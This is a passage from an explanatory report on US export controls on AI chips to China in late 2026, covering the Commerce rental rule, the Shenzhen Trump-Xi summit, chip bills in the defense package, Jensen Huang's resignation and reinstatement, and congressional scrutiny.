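*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Huang resigned four days before BIS published the rule. The scandal may have determined when the rule came out, and perhaps whether it did, but officials probably did not draft such a long and technical rule in four days.

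Commerce Secretary Lutnick had resisted the controls, and an editorial in the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, urged Congress to make sure he enforces them, according to RealClearPolitics' *Congress Must Hold Lutnick To the New China Chip Rule* (2026). Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. By another account, which could also be true, Commerce paused at the Justice Department's request, which would be routine in a criminal case.

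Two of Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Elon Musk, publicly doubted that Alice Huang was a spy. Sacks presented Jensen Huang's fall as a victory for what he called Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. He evidently saw the scandal as part of the dispute over how dangerous AI is and thus how tightly to restrict it.

Bessent won the argument over the text, but Lutnick oversees BIS, which decides on licenses. Bessent has also led trade negotiations with China, so he may value the restrictions partly as something to bargain with.

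A White House spokesman said the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips for American companies (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That is true of Blackwell chips sold directly to China, but not of the H20, which the administration banned and then allowed within four months, or of rented Blackwell chips, which it did not act on until November.

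### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rental rule took effect. Bessent sat beside Trump. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

Accounts differ on what the two leaders agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and to maintain the trade truce that expires in January. It also says they discussed about $60 billion in tariff reductions. But EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) says the meetings produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The leaders may have agreed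 on goals without settling any terms. A day later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still described the tariff deal as unfinished.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes Trump and Xi left unresolved. In its summary of the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. No account reports that Trump offered to withdraw the rental rule.

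He can make a concession without withdrawing it, because the administration can approve licenses under it. The deadline for extending the truce is January 10, 2027, and data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have until February 17 to get their licenses. Beijing could ask for some of those licenses in return for extending the truce.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the administration for the new restrictions. That gives them a reason to deal with Trump himself. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said. But Trump is useful to Xi only as long as he can grant what Xi wants,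 and Congress was preparing to stop him from granting one of those things.

### The bills in the defense package

Separate bills on chip exports often stall, so their supporters tried to attach three of them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

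Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it on December 3, shortly before Huang testified to his committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying he had never before signaled support for the bills. The table, which draws largely on Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), shows where the main bills stood on December 4.

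| Bill | Main requirements | In the planned defense package? |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limits on remote access; 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar controls | Yes |
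| GAIN AI Act | American customers get the first chance to buy AI chips before companies can sell them to countries under an arms embargo | No |

The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Negotiators still have to merge the two versions, and both chambers have to pass the result before it goes to the president.

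Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House, where his Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a wide margin in January 2026. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, champions it in the Senate. BIS already presumes it will refuse licenses for Blackwell chips, so the bill's ban on selling them to China would not immediately reduce what China can buy. It would mainly stop Trump from changing that policy, for example in a deal with Xi. If the bill became law in January 2027, the ban would last until at least July 2028. Blackwell chips would then be more than three years old, while the H200 was about two years old when Trump allowed its sale to China.

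The bill would let H200 sales continue but give Congress 30 days to block a license. That power may be weak, because if Congress has to pass a joint resolution, as it does to stop a foreign arms sale, the president can veto it. No such resolution has ever stopped an arms sale. Congress would still learn of a license before the chips ship. In 2026, the public learned of the H200 approvals six months after BIS had drawn up its list.

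The AI OVERWATCH Act also includes limits on remote access, in language backed by Senator McCormick. His separate bill on the subject has not left committee.

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House. Days before Scott gave his approval, Nvidia voluntarily took a step toward the act's requirements by announcing that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Huang told senators that not every customer or country would accept the tracking. If the law required it, those customers could not buy untracked chips from another American company.

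The MATCH Act would extend the equipment controls to machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. During the negotiations, its supporters gave up an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China and agreed to let foreign companies do so with American permission. That is a large concession if BIS grants permission freely, because Chinese factories depend on foreign engineers and spare parts. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to use the 150 days to ask for exceptions.

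The GAIN AI Act shows how such measures can fail. Senator Jim Banks introduced it as a separate bill in November 2025, according to his *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). The Senate had already put a version into the previous year's defense bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it. At the December hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat him.

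Some conservatives still want chip controls out of the defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress can protect American technology without harming the companies that make AI chips. Trump could also veto the bill, though Congress overrode his veto of an earlier defense bill in January 2021.

### Huang's resignation and return

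Huang resigned on November 12 after leaks revealed his affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. When he offered to come back, Nvidia's board first said it had no plans to reinstate him, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026). On November 23 the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List the same day.

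Trump took credit for the reversal, telling CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Says He Talked Nvidia Into Bringing Back Jensen Huang*). He said his administration had looked into the concerns about Huang and found no security problem. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have officials reassure the board.

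The president was thus helping to choose the head of a company whose export licenses his administration decides. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also given $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. The donation does not prove that Nvidia bought favor, and officials told CBS News that Trump acted out of concern for the economy. But a license for Nvidia will now look suspicious to many members of Congress even when BIS has good reasons for granting it. *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the decision to reinstate Huang raised serious concerns about the administration's role in the company.

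House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

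Huang's denial concerns what Nvidia believed, but much of the policy dispute is about what the company should have found out. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that those companies' users were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem". His answer supports the case for the customer checks in the November rule, even though they would make his chips harder to sell.

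Huang still wanted to sell to China. He told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government permits it. She called that "totally unacceptable". Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said he did not believe Huang and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

### The two parties

In Congress, both parties' leaders on this issue want tighter restrictions. Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Warren supports all three bills in the defense package. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that a hearing in June had already shown support in both parties for keeping the American lead.

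Scott and Warren disagree more about whom to blame. Scott focused on whether companies had broken the law. Warren also asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk, and accused him of lying to justify his sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia says that it complied with the export controls. Unlike most Republican supporters of chip restrictions, Warren also wants to rein in AI development in the United States.

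Himes is in the mainstream of this group, though he spoke of slowing the flow of chips and Scott wants to stop it. The AI OVERWATCH Act fits his view fairly well, because it delays sales of one generation of chips for a limited time and could allow their sale later, when they matter less.

The Senate Banking Committee began investigating the administration before the new Congress convened. In November John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Scott to question Lutnick, Bessent and BIS head Kessler together, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). The committee has since authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

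### A Democratic House

From January 2027, Democrats will chair the House committees and can issue subpoenas without Republican support. Meeks is the obvious candidate to lead Foreign Affairs. The committee could request the licenses that BIS has granted since May 2026, including any for rented chips, and vote to publish them. Analysts could then see how strictly BIS applies the November rule. Rhodium Group describes the election as a Democratic sweep of Congress, which would give Warren a good chance of chairing the Senate Banking Committee.

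An administration can resist such demands for years. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. A dispute that long over chip records would run past the next presidential election.

The House could also use its say over spending to fund more inspectors for BIS, or to make part of the Commerce Department's budget depend on regular reports about licenses. The Senate would have to agree and Trump would have to sign the spending bill, but presidents find it harder to veto a whole department's budget than a separate bill on chips.

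If Congress drops the three measures from the defense bill, they will expire when its term ends in early January. A Democratic House could pass new versions within weeks, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
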